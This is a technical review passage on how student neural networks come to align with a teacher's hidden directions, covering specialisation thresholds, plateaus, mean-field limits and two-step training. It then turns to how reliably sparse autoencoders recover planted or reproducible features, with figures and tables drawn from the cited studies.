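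Such a student can learn a good deal before it aligns with any teacher neuron. Suppose there are 200 inputs and 100 neurons, which gives 20,000 weights. In the Hermite expansion, the linear part of the teacher depends on 200 numbers, the quadratic part on 20,100 and the degree-three part on about 1.35 million. With some tens of thousands of examples, the student can learn the linear part fully and the quadratic part approximately by estimating each number separately. The degree-three part has too many numbers for this, so the student can learn it only by finding the 100 directions that generate them all. Until then, the degree-three part acts like extra noise in the labels.

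Barbier and colleagues call this stage the universal phase because the error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or ±1. The student fits combinations of the teacher's weight vectors wⱼ and readouts aⱼ, such as Σ aⱼwⱼ and Σ aⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ, but its alignment with each wⱼ vanishes as d grows. For tanh, which has no quadratic part, the error stays flat throughout this phase and then drops suddenly when the neurons specialise.

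*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the threshold by comparing the free entropy, a full version of the score S, of the universal (unaligned) and specialised (aligned) solutions. The threshold is the smallest value of n/d² at which the specialised solution's free entropy is at least as high as the universal solution's.

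Knowing the weight distribution can make even a teacher with squaring activations identifiable. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* explains that rotating Gaussian weights gives equally plausible Gaussian weights, so the student can't identify the teacher's. If every weight is known to be +1 or −1, almost every rotation gives impossible weights. Only reordering the neurons and flipping their signs remain, so specialisation becomes possible.

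### Strong neurons first

A teacher neuron with readout a contributes to the variance of the labels in proportion to a², but finding its direction in d dimensions is equally hard for every neuron. When the readouts differ, neurons with larger readouts can therefore be learned from less data.

Barbier and colleagues tested this on a tanh teacher with 200 inputs and 100 neurons. Half of its readouts were ±1.34 and half were ±0.45. The theory predicts that the student aligns with the strong half first. It aligns with the weak half only at about n = 5d², or 200,000 examples, which is ten per weight. The test error barely changes at this second transition, because the weak neurons contribute only a tenth of the variance. Someone who judged the student by its error could therefore not notice that the student had missed half of the teacher's directions.

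If the teacher's readouts vary continuously, as Gaussian readouts do, the neurons specialise one after another, from the strongest to the weakest. If all the readouts are equal, almost all the neurons specialise together, which makes the transition more abrupt. The transition also comes later than for the strongest neurons of a teacher with unequal readouts.

### Inner layers before outer ones

In a network with two hidden layers, the second layer receives the first layer's outputs, so a student can't align its second-layer weights with the teacher's while its first-layer neurons correspond to none of the teacher's. In Barbier and colleagues' equations, the second layer's alignment can be above zero only if the first layer's is. However, the student can learn part of the product of the two weight matrices before it learns either matrix, just as it can learn the quadratic part of a shallow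 teacher without learning the directions.

The order was tested on a teacher with 200 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 tanh neurons each and Gaussian readouts. The first layer specialised first. The second layer began to specialise at about 112,000 examples (n = 2.8d², where d is the number of inputs) for 30,000 weights, starting with the neurons that had the largest readouts.

First-layer neurons also differ in how much data they need, even when all the readouts are equal. The amount depends on a neuron's total effect on the output through the second layer, which varies from neuron to neuron when the second-layer weights are random.

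For networks with three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues solved only the case where the activation has no linear or quadratic part. In that case, all the layers begin to specialise at the same amount of data, but the inner ones are better aligned. Deeper teachers also need more data per layer.

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) finds that alignment starts in a similar way in networks with two hidden layers and the same kind of activation. When n is on the order of the number of first-layer weights, the first layer and the strongest second-layer neurons abruptly align at the same time. The remaining second-layer neurons align as n grows. If the readouts fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the number of second-layer neurons learned grows as the square root of n, so learning twice as many takes four times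 as much data.

### What rests on the replica method

The thresholds in these studies depend on the average of ln Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−β × loss) over all possible students. This average is hard to compute directly, so the replica method first computes the average of Zˢ for whole numbers s, which describes s copies of the student that share a dataset. It then extends the formula to s near zero, where (Zˢ − 1)/s approaches ln Z. There is no general proof that this extension is valid.

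The calculations also assume that every pair of copies is related in the same way. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues suggest that dropping this assumption may be necessary to explain why random starts specialise so late. They also take the number of inputs to infinity before the number of neurons, although they found that ten neurons were enough for good agreement with simulations.

For networks as wide as their input, Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the formulas are exact when there is one hidden layer and the activation has no quadratic part, as with tanh. They have a partial proof for a special case. When the activation has a quadratic part, as with ReLU, some steps in the derivation may be only approximate.

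For squaring neurons with Gaussian weights, a rigorous result shows that the true alignment is zero. But when the network has fewer neurons than inputs, solving the formulas numerically gives a positive alignment, even though the free entropy is within about 1 per cent of the correct value. Numerical error may be the cause, since the free entropy hardly changes with the alignment. Still, a formula can give an accurate free entropy and the wrong answer on whether the student has found the directions.

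The simulations support the theory well for ReLU and tanh. Barbier and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to move through weight space. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the measured errors and the alignments for each readout size followed the predicted curves. They also tested the theory by replacing the Gaussian inputs with handwritten digits reduced to 12 × 12 pixels, keeping a random tanh teacher to generate the labels. The predicted error was again accurate, except with few examples.

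Most of the simulations that confirm the specialised state started at the teacher's own weights. They show that the state exists and has the predicted alignment, but not that training can reach it. When the readouts took only a few distinct values, the same sampler, started from random weights, stalled in the universal phase for a time that grew exponentially with d. Online training may also need far more data. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* estimates that the number of samples needed for specialisation in online training grows as the r-th power of the width, where r is the lowest degree above two in the activation.

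## Very wide networks and the delay before neurons specialise

How far each neuron in a student has to move depends on the number of neurons and the scale of the output. Suppose the student has m neurons and computes s Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where each readout aᵢ is 1 or −1 and the scale s is fixed. If every weight vector moves a distance δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about smδ, so a fixed change in the output requires each neuron to move by about 1/(sm). Two choices of s are common, and they lead to opposite predictions about alignment as m goes to infinity.

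### The lazy limit and the mean-field limit

With s = 1/√m, each neuron has to move by only 1/√m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. This is called the lazy limit, or the neural tangent kernel limit. In a network with a million neurons, a weight vector of length one moves by about 0.001, while its chance alignment with a teacher direction in 1,000 dimensions is already about 0.03. The network can still fit its data because a million tiny changes add up, but it acts as a linear model with fixed random features. Each neuron's alignment with the teacher directions therefore stays at its random initial value, however low the loss gets.

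Lazy training can also need more data. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) compares the two limits for a target with one direction, and in both the number of examples needed grows as a power of d. The exponent is proportional to the degree of the target polynomial in the lazy limit, and to the polynomial's information exponent, which can be much smaller, in the other limit.

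The other limit, the mean-field limit, has s = 1/m, so each neuron has to move by a distance of order one. The learning rate grows with m to make this possible in a fixed time. With infinitely many neurons, the state of the network is a distribution over weight vectors. Bach and Chizat treat the neurons as particles, each moving downhill on a landscape that depends on the whole population. The squared error is a convex function of the distribution, since mixing two populations half and half averages their outputs. But gradient descent can still get stuck because it moves neurons continuously and can't mix populations in this way. Their convergence theorem therefore requires an initial distribution that covers every direction.

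For a teacher with one neuron, the mean-field limit predicts how the distribution of alignments changes. The distribution starts as a narrow bell curve around zero, with a width of about 1/√d, and the neurons at its edges escape first. Glasgow and colleagues simulated this for a target with information exponent 4 in 32 dimensions. The neurons escaped at very different times and then converged to the teacher's direction, up to sign.

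### How wide a network must be to follow the limit

The mean-field prediction describes an infinitely wide network, so it is useful only if a network of reasonable width stays close to it. Bach and Chizat's only estimates of the necessary width were exponential in the training time. This is a serious problem for targets with a high information exponent p, where the search takes a time of order d^(p/2−1). With p = 4 and d = 100, the time is about 100, and a width of e¹⁰⁰ would be about 10⁴³ neurons.

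Glasgow and colleagues get a better bound by comparing each neuron with an imaginary twin that starts at the same weights but moves as it would in the infinite network. The older bounds assume that any gap between the two grows at the fastest possible rate throughout training. But a neuron that is still searching moves slowly, and so does the gap. If the alignment follows du/dt = u^(p−1), a small gap δ follows

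dδ/dt = (p − 1)u^(p−2) δ

which makes δ proportional to u^(p−1). For p = 4 and d = 100, the alignment rises from about 0.1 to 1, so the gap grows about a thousandfold instead of by a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

The neurons also affect each other. In principle, one neuron could amplify its error and pass it to a second that is about to escape, and so on, until the total error was exponentially large. The theorem rules this out by assuming a limit on how sensitive the average neuron is to the others, which Glasgow and colleagues verify for one teacher neuron with an even activation and p of at least 4. The resulting width is polynomial in d, but at d^(13p) it is about 10⁷⁸ neurons for p = 4 and d = 32. The proof is clearly far from tight. In their simulations, the squared difference between the outputs of narrower and wider networks fell at least as fast as 1/m. They had chosen the targets to look for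 a case where this failed, and found none.

A different difficulty arises late in training, when the loss is low but still falling slowly. In *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, Glasgow and Bruna (2026) prove that the gap in output stays small forever if the infinite network's loss falls faster than 1/t². The numbers of neurons, examples and steps needed to reach a loss of ε are then polynomial in d/ε. The theorem requires a smooth activation and an initial plateau that lasts at most a time of order log d, whereas the 2025 theorem covers a slow start.

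The later theorem controls only the output, and the neurons themselves may drift away from their twins. Glasgow and Bruna explain this with a simple equation. Let X be the gap along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, and suppose that the finite width exerts a constant push of √λ·ε:

dX/dt = −λX + √λ·ε

The gap X settles at ε/√λ, while its effect on the output, √λ·X, settles at ε. If ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, the gap reaches 1, the length of a typical weight vector, but the output is off by only 0.01. Glasgow and Bruna expect such flat directions when the best solution spreads its neurons over a continuum of directions. When there are only a few teacher directions, the loss can pull nearby neurons back to them, and the 2025 theorem uses this to control the neurons as well as the output.

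The infinite-width limit can also predict learning that is too fast if weight vectors are free to grow. In 10,000 dimensions, an initial alignment of 0.1 is ten standard deviations from zero, so only about one neuron in 10²³ starts with one that large. An infinite network contains such neurons, and for a target with p = 4 and an activation such as ReLU, they can grow until they dominate the output. The network then learns in a time of order √d = 100. A network of any practical width has no such neurons, so it needs a time of order d = 10,000.

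### Teachers that grow with the student

These theorems let the student's width grow while the teacher stays simple. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou and colleagues let both networks grow. Teacher and student each have k neurons, and k rises in proportion to the input dimension d. All readout weights equal one, the output is scaled by 1/√k, and the teacher's weights are random. The student takes one step per fresh example, with learning rate η, and then rescales its weight matrix to a fixed total length. The lengths of individual neurons' weight vectors can change, but in practice they stay close to the average.

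The student learns the linear part of the teacher first. This part depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. Let q be the inner product of the student's sum with the teacher's, suitably scaled, and let Q be the value it would have if the two sums were equal. Each step changes q by

(2ημ₁²/d)(Q − q)

so q approaches Q exponentially, over about d/(2ημ₁²) steps. For ReLU, μ₁ = 1/2, which gives 2d/η. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.1, that is 20,000 steps.

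The quadratic part depends on the much larger matrix WᵀW and takes on the order of d²/η steps. For k = d, the time scale is kd/(4ημ₂²), or about 16 million steps in a ReLU network with 1,000 inputs.

The loss then stops falling. Their formula gives an initial loss of 0.68 for ReLU and a plateau at 0.023, so the loss has fallen by 97 per cent without the student finding any of the teacher's directions. The student's weights are a rotated version of the teacher's, as in a network of squaring neurons. Unlike on Saad and Solla's plateau, each student neuron is a different random mixture of the teacher neurons.

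This mixing raises the alignments slightly. The average squared alignment between a student and a teacher neuron rises from 1/d, the chance value, to 1/d + 1/k. With k = d = 1,000, a typical alignment rises from 0.032 to 0.045, and the largest of a student neuron's 1,000 alignments rises from about 0.12 to about 0.17. Comparing the largest alignments with those of random vectors would therefore show a clear signal, although no student neuron has specialised in a single teacher neuron.

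Up to this point, the theory needs to track only a few averages of the overlap matrix. It assumes that the student–teacher alignments are normally distributed, with a mean and width set by these averages. With k = 400 and d = 100, the predicted loss closely matched simulations with ReLU, tanh and ELU until the end of the plateau. (ELU equals z for positive z and eᶻ − 1 for negative z.) For the activation z + (z² − 1)/2, which has no terms above second order, the prediction held until the loss reached zero, without the neurons specialising.

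### The equation for one alignment

For other activations, specialisation depends on r, the lowest degree above two with a non-zero Hermite coefficient. It is 3 for tanh and ELU and 4 for ReLU. Once the student has the linear and quadratic parts right, they no longer contribute to the average gradient, and the degree-r term is the lowest one left. Let u be the alignment between a student neuron and one teacher neuron, and write c for μᵣ²/r!. Then

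du/dt ≈ (2rηc/kd) u^(r−1)

where t counts steps. This is the equation for a single neuron with information exponent r, but slower by a factor of order kd/η. The factor of 1/k is there because teacher and student both divide their outputs by √k, so each pair of neurons accounts for only a small share of the error.

Dividing by u^(r−1) and integrating from a starting value u₀ gives

t ≈ kd/(2r(r−2)ηc) × [u₀^−(r−2) − u^−(r−2)]

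A student neuron has k teacher neurons to choose from, and the one it is already closest to has a head start. So the relevant u₀ is the largest of k roughly normal alignments, which is of order √(log k / k). Since u₀ is small, the first term in the bracket dominates, and it is of order (k/log k)^((r−2)/2). The factor kd is proportional to k². Multiplying the two gives a time of order

k^(1+r/2) / (log k)^((r−2)/2)

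for a fixed learning rate. The next table shows by how much each stage lengthens as the network grows, with k/d and η fixed.

| Stage | Order of growth | k from 200 to 400 | k from 200 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear part | k | 2 times | 10 times |
| Quadratic part | k² | 4 times | 100 times |
| Specialisation, r = 3 | k^2.5 / (log k)^0.5 | 5.3 times | 264 times |
| Specialisation, r = 4 | k³ / log k | 7.1 times | 697 times |

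The plateau therefore takes up a growing share of training as networks widen, and more so for ReLU than for tanh or ELU. If the equation is accurate, the best alignment in the ReLU network with k = d = 1,000 and η = 0.1 takes about 3 billion steps to rise from 0.17 to 0.5, nearly 200 times as long as the quadratic stage. Those steps use 3,000 fresh examples per weight, whereas the threshold in the equilibrium theories is a few examples per weight.

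The weak point of this derivation is that it follows only one alignment. At the start of the plateau, the combined influence of the other neurons can be about as strong as the signal u^(r−1), and the argument doesn't rule out the two cancelling. Zhou and colleagues assume that they don't cancel on average, and checked this in simulations.

They also measured the delay directly, using the activation z + (z² − 1)/2 plus a small term of degree 3, 4, 5 or 6, with k = d up to 560 and η = 0.1 throughout. They took specialisation to occur when the best-matching score rose 0.1 above its plateau value. For all four degrees, the delay grew with k as the formula predicts.

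### Noise, and how the quadratic part suppresses it

The formula describes gradient flow, but a step on a single example also has a random part. The random part lengthens the weight matrix, and the rescaling afterwards shrinks every alignment a little. At learning rate η, the shrinkage of an alignment u per step is proportional to η²u, while its growth is proportional to ηu^(r−1). If η is too large, shrinkage exceeds growth at the start and the neuron never specialises. The two balance at the initial alignment u₀ when η is of order u₀^(r−2), so the largest usable learning rate falls with width as (log k / k)^((r−2)/2).

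Putting this learning rate into the gradient-flow time gives the number of samples:

k^r / (log k)^(r−2)

Going from 200 to 400 neurons now multiplies the number of examples needed by 7.1 for r = 3 and by 12.5 for r = 4. The number needed is about k times the d^(r−1) examples it takes to learn a single neuron with information exponent r, because each student neuron has to align with one teacher neuron while the contributions of all k are still mixed together.

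In the simulations, however, η = 0.1 worked at every size. Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation they call quadratic shielding. The step on one example is proportional to the error times σ′(w·x)x. On the plateau, the error is small because it contains only terms of degree r and above, but σ′ still contains the large linear and quadratic parts of the activation. Most of the noise therefore disturbs the sum of the student's weight vectors and the matrix WᵀW, which the student has already learned. The linear and quadratic signals correct these disturbances much faster than specialisation proceeds, so this part of the noise never accumulates.

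The remainder is weaker by a factor of about a/c, where a is the average of σ′(z)². A ReLU neuron has slope one on half of its inputs, so a = 0.5. Since c is 0.0066, the ratio is about 75. The usable learning rate rises and the number of samples falls by this factor, but the power of k stays the same.

The calculation assumes the weights stay in the set where the linear and quadratic parts are exactly right, which ordinary training doesn't enforce. To test it, Zhou and colleagues started 16 copies of a student from the same weights on the plateau, trained them on different examples, and measured how quickly their alignments spread apart. The spread grew in proportion to c over short times, as expected from unshielded noise, and in proportion to c² over times longer than the quadratic stage, as expected with shielding. This supports the mechanism well, at least for k = d = 100 and degrees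 3 and 4. The k^r rule has less support, because noise did not limit the learning rate in the simulations.

### How neurons specialise with different activations

In networks with 200 neurons and 50 inputs, a histogram of all the alignments has a single bell shape until the end of the plateau. Then a few alignments separate from the rest. By the end of training, the alignment of each matched pair has moved to the edge of the histogram, while all the others still form a bell around zero. The intermediate stages depend on the activation function.

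With ReLU, the terms above degree one are all even, so turning towards a teacher neuron and turning away from it reduce the loss equally well at this stage. Each student neuron keeps the sign of its alignment from the plateau, and the matched alignments split into a group near 1 and a group near −1. GELU, leaky ReLU, softplus and several similar activations have the same property. Since the readouts are fixed at one, the reversed neurons leave the network in a spurious minimum, like those Safran and Shamir found.

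Tanh has only odd terms, so it skips the quadratic stage, and its students all turn in the right direction. During the transition, some pairs of student neurons briefly point in opposite directions, and their outputs cancel because tanh is odd. This lowers the loss, because the higher-degree output of an unmatched neuron is unrelated to the teacher and only adds error. The pairs later separate, and each neuron aligns with its own teacher neuron.

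ELU has both odd and even terms. Its cubic term usually becomes active first and determines the signs, so no neurons are reversed and no pairs cancel. Several student neurons may turn towards the same teacher neuron at first, and one-to-one matching appears only later.

Once each student has its own teacher, moving the alignments from one fixed value to another, say from 0.5 to 0.9, takes on the order of k² steps, fewer than the plateau by a factor that grows with k. If all the matched alignments equal u, the leading term of their growth rate is proportional to u^(r−1)(1 − u²), as for a single neuron. The alignments end at 1 for tanh and ELU, while for ReLU some end at 1 and others at −1, in proportions that depend on how training starts and proceeds.

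Zhou and colleagues also started an ELU student near the teacher, with an alignment of about 0.9 for every pair. Five equations predicted the entire training run from that starting point. A run that starts from random weights has no comparably simple description, because nobody has found a small set of averages that describes the moment when alignments leave the bell curve.

### Two steps on the same examples

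The long plateau depends on the network seeing each example only once. As with a single neuron, reusing examples can reveal directions that fresh examples don't. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, show that this remains true when the width N, the number of examples n and the dimension d all grow in proportion. Their target is a sum of functions, each depending on one of a fixed number of perpendicular directions. They take two large gradient steps on the first layer and keep the readouts fixed.

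The first step moves every neuron along nearly the same vector, (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. This vector estimates the target's linear part, so it can align only with directions that appear in that part. For the target He₃(v·x), which has no linear part, the vector is only noise.

The second step can add several new vectors of the form

(1/n) Σ yᵢŷᵢ^q xᵢ, with q = 1, 2, …

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for example i of the linear estimate from the first step. If the batch is the same, ŷᵢ contains the term (d/n)yᵢ, so the vector for q = 2 contains the cubed label yᵢ³, whose linear part points along v. With a fresh batch, ŷᵢ contains no copy of yᵢ, and Moniri and Hassani prove that the new vectors never align with a direction that lacks a linear part.

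The step sizes determine how many of these vectors stand out from the random initial weights. If they grow as N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the number is α₂/(1/2 − α₁), rounded down and capped at the activation's degree minus one. With α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4 it is 2, just enough for He₃. With both exponents at 0.3 it is 1, and the student fails to recover v. If the exponents add up to less than 1/2, the second step on the same batch achieves no more than a single larger step would.

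Moniri and Hassani tested the first of these settings on He₃ with 20,000 tanh neurons, 14,000 dimensions and 40,000 examples. They looked at the singular vectors of the weight matrix, the input directions that account for most of its variation. After two steps on the same batch, two of these vectors stood out, the stronger being the noise vector from the first step and the other being aligned with v. When the second step used a fresh batch, none was aligned with v.

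This doesn't settle how long specialisation would be delayed in a student like Zhou and colleagues' if it reused its examples, because their teacher has as many directions as neurons, and they leave the question open. It also doesn't mean that individual neurons have specialised. In Moniri and Hassani's formula, the second step moves a typical neuron along the useful vector by an amount of order 1/√N. For 20,000 neurons that is about 0.007, close to the chance alignment of about 0.008 in 14,000 dimensions. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would see nothing unusual, because the direction shows up only in the weight matrix as a whole.

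## Reading features from networks whose target is unknown

The teacher weights for a language model are unknown, so researchers rely on indirect checks. They test whether independently trained networks agree, whether a method finds features planted in artificial data, or whether neuron activity alone is enough to identify which neurons matter. In teacher–student models the true directions are known, so researchers can use them to measure how reliable each check is.

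### Agreement between independently trained networks

If two networks trained on different examples learn the same directions, we might conclude that both found something real. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) calculates how much agreement to expect. The teacher is linear, y = w*·x + noise, and each student is a two-layer linear network. The signal-to-noise ratio S is the variance of w*·x divided by the variance of the noise.

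When such a student starts from small weights, its hidden neurons all line up with a single input direction, so comparing two students means comparing two vectors. With more examples than dimensions, each student learns w* plus an error that comes from the noise. The error is largest in input directions that the examples barely cover. Averaged over all directions, its variance relative to the signal is 1/(S(α − 1)), where α = n/d is the number of examples per dimension. The two students share w* but have independent errors, so the correlation between their vectors is

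ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1

With fewer examples than dimensions, each student learns only the part of w* that lies in the span of its own examples, and the formula becomes

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1

The factor α appears in front because the two students learn different random parts of w*. (The proof assumes that both datasets have the same principal directions. Under that assumption the factor would drop out, so the formula fits independent datasets better than its derivation does.)

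In this model, the agreement also equals the square of each student's alignment with w*, because independent errors in random directions don't add to the agreement. The last column of the table uses this relation.

| Examples per dimension | Agreement, S = 1 | Agreement, S = 5 | Alignment with teacher, S = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
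| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Agreement always rises with the signal-to-noise ratio, but more data can lower it. At n = d, the student can only just fit every noisy label, and doing so takes very large weights in directions the data covers poorly. These weights far outweigh the student's component along w*, which lowers agreement.

Umar and Laio found the same pattern in ReLU students with 200 inputs and 20 hidden neurons. Agreement was lowest, but not zero, when there were about as many examples as weights. They also trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate sets of up to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Agreement was again lowest near the point where a network can just fit its training set, and randomly changing some labels reduced it. Results on handwritten digits were similar. In these image experiments, both networks in a pair started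 from the same initial weights, which may explain some of their agreement.

Low error did not guarantee agreement. When there were more examples than weights, ReLU students trained at different signal-to-noise ratios had nearly the same error but different levels of agreement.

In the linear model, agreement between students is good evidence of truth only because their errors are independent. If training pushes every student towards the same wrong direction, they agree perfectly. For example, if all the neurons of two students collapse onto the average of 200 perpendicular teacher directions, the students' agreement is 1, but their alignment with each teacher direction is only 0.07. Students that share a training set can also agree without having found the teacher's directions, for example when they memorise it.

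Umar and Laio measure agreement between two networks by finding, for each input, the input with the most similar hidden activations in one network, then checking how close the same two inputs are in the other. Rotating a hidden layer's activations doesn't change these distances, so two networks can get a perfect score even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other. The score therefore can't show whether either network recovered the target's true directions.

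### More features than neurons

Comparing neurons makes sense only if each feature has its own neuron, which isn't always the case. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store more features than the networks had neurons. When the features were sparse, meaning that few were active at once, the networks stored them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

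With two neurons and five sparse features, the feature directions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If one of them points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activations for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The neuron responds to every feature, so labeling it with a single concept would not describe it accurately.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate such features. It takes the activations h of a layer, computes a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and reconstructs h as

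ĥ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ

Each entry of z is a latent, and its decoder direction dⱼ is the autoencoder's estimate of one feature. Training reduces |h − ĥ|² while limiting the number of active latents. The original version adds a penalty λΣ|zⱼ|. TopK keeps only the K largest latents for each input, BatchTopK keeps K per input on average over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders also require the first latents in z to reconstruct h reasonably well on their own.

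Accurate reconstruction isn't enough to identify the directions. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for linear autoencoders with perpendicular decoder directions. Any rotation of those directions reconstructs every input equally well, and squaring neurons have the same ambiguity.

A sparsity penalty can break this tie. Suppose two features point along the axes and only one is active at a time. The correct dictionary (the set of decoder directions) reconstructs (1, 0) with one latent of size 1. A dictionary rotated by 45° needs two latents of size 0.71, so its penalty, the sum of the latent sizes, is 41 per cent higher.

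But sparsity can favour the wrong directions. Suppose the first feature stands for "dog" and the second for "golden retriever", which is active only when "dog" is. The correct dictionary needs two latents, with a total size of 2, to reconstruct (1, 1). If the second decoder direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, a single latent of size 1.41 is enough. The wrong dictionary therefore has a lower sparsity penalty, even though it also reconstructs every input perfectly.

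### Tests with planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each example was the sum of about 20 of these directions with random positive strengths. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and were set to use 20 at a time on average, matching the true values, which nobody would know for a language model.

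When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an alignment above 0.8 with any latent. A feature's best match among 3,200 random latents would have an alignment just under 0.4, so 0.8 is well above chance.

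In a more realistic test, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million examples to 6 in a hundred. All four methods each explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. The methods mostly found the common features. This makes sense for a method that minimises reconstruction error, because the most common 8 per cent of features here account for about 55 per cent of all activations. Student networks likewise learn the teacher's strong neurons first when its readouts are unequal.

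In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) make the artificial data more like language. They put 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, make some features likely to occur together, and arrange 10,880 of them in trees where a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any autoencoder trained on it has latents.

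They then used each latent as a detector for the planted feature it matched best. Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest F1 score, about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of occurrences detected, and 1 is perfect.) Logistic regression trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most common features scored 0.974. So the activations contain the information, and it is easy to read with labels, but the autoencoders, which had no labels, did not separate it as well.

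The autoencoder that reconstructed its inputs best was among the worst at recovering the planted directions. It used matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time to fit what is left of the input. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the directions overlap more, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse.

Nested features are hard to recover even in small experiments. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran 200 sparse autoencoder fits on data with nested features, covering ten of 165 planned combinations of settings. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full dictionary. The median best alignment was 0.5 to 0.7, below the required 0.95, and the autoencoders used about ten times too many latents per example. The exact minimum of the objective merges nested features in the two-feature case, but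 these autoencoders didn't merge them. Training therefore seems to have stopped away from the minimum, as it often does for students as wide as their teacher.

### Matching a neuron's activation rate to its feature

These failures may occur partly because autoencoder neurons are active too often or too rarely. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that a neuron reliably recovers a feature if the share of inputs that activate the neuron (p) is close to the share that contain the feature (f).

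A simple example suggests why. Suppose a feature occurs in 1 per cent of inputs and a neuron is active on all the inputs that contain it. If the neuron is active on nothing else, every input that changes its weights contains the feature. If it is active on half of all inputs, only 2 per cent of the inputs that change its weights contain the feature, and the rest pull the weights in other directions. A neuron that is active less often than the feature responds to only some of the feature's occurrences, perhaps the ones that also contain another particular feature, and may learn a mixture of the two.

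The rates needn't match exactly. Up to logarithmic factors, the theory of Chen and colleagues allows

f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, d·f)

where d is the dimension of the activations. For a feature that occurs in one of every 10,000 inputs in 50 dimensions, the neuron can be active on between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent of inputs.

In practice, the frequencies of the features are unknown, so the training method divides the neurons into groups with different target activation rates, which might range from 10 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. It lowers a neuron's bias when the neuron exceeds its target rate and raises the bias when the neuron is almost never active.

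Chen and colleagues tested this on 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half of the examples contained 3 features and half contained 20. The next table gives the share of features that had an alignment of at least 0.9 with some neuron.

| Method | Features recovered |
|---|---|
| TopK, K = 20 | 98.4% |
| TopK, K = 30 | 24.2% |
| TopK, K = 50 | 23.4% |
| Groups covering a wide range of rates | 100% |
| Groups covering the wrong range | 3.9% |

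The strict threshold matters because the autoencoders had 8,192 neurons. Among that many random directions in 42 dimensions, the best match for a given feature would already have an alignment of about 0.6.

They also prove that a simplified version with a single target rate recovers every feature. The theorem assumes random Gaussian feature directions, equally common features, and a fixed number of equally strong features per example. The required width grows exponentially with the number of features per example.

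The same method recovers every planted feature, but it reproduced few of its own features across runs on a language model. Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 66,000 neurons on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from six random starts. Only 0.37 per cent of the neurons in one run had a match above 0.9 in another, compared with 0.32 per cent for TopK. Almost all of the matched neurons were among the tenth of neurons with the highest peak activations.

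### Autoencoders trained from different seeds

Other studies use a lower threshold and find more agreement, though still far from complete. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to decompose the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

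Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated such training 96 times on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each time. They counted two features as a match if their alignment was at least 0.7. That threshold is far above chance, but it allows about half of a matched feature's squared length to lie in other directions. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

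The features that reappeared were active more than twice as often as those that did not, and removing them damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many of the others.

The unstable features differed from run to run but spanned much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with planted features in 32 dimensions, giving 80 features random directions and putting another 20 in a shared plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 matched their true directions less well, and each reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. The autoencoders recovered the shared plane without reliably recovering the directions within it. This may explain many of the unstable features in GPT-2, though the experiment doesn't prove that it explains all of them.

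As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens (pieces of text), the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The original autoencoder with a sparsity penalty was much more stable than TopK, with 0.3 per cent unstable features in one setting, but it explained less of the variance. Its stability doesn't show that its features were closer to the truth, since a method can make the same mistake in every run.

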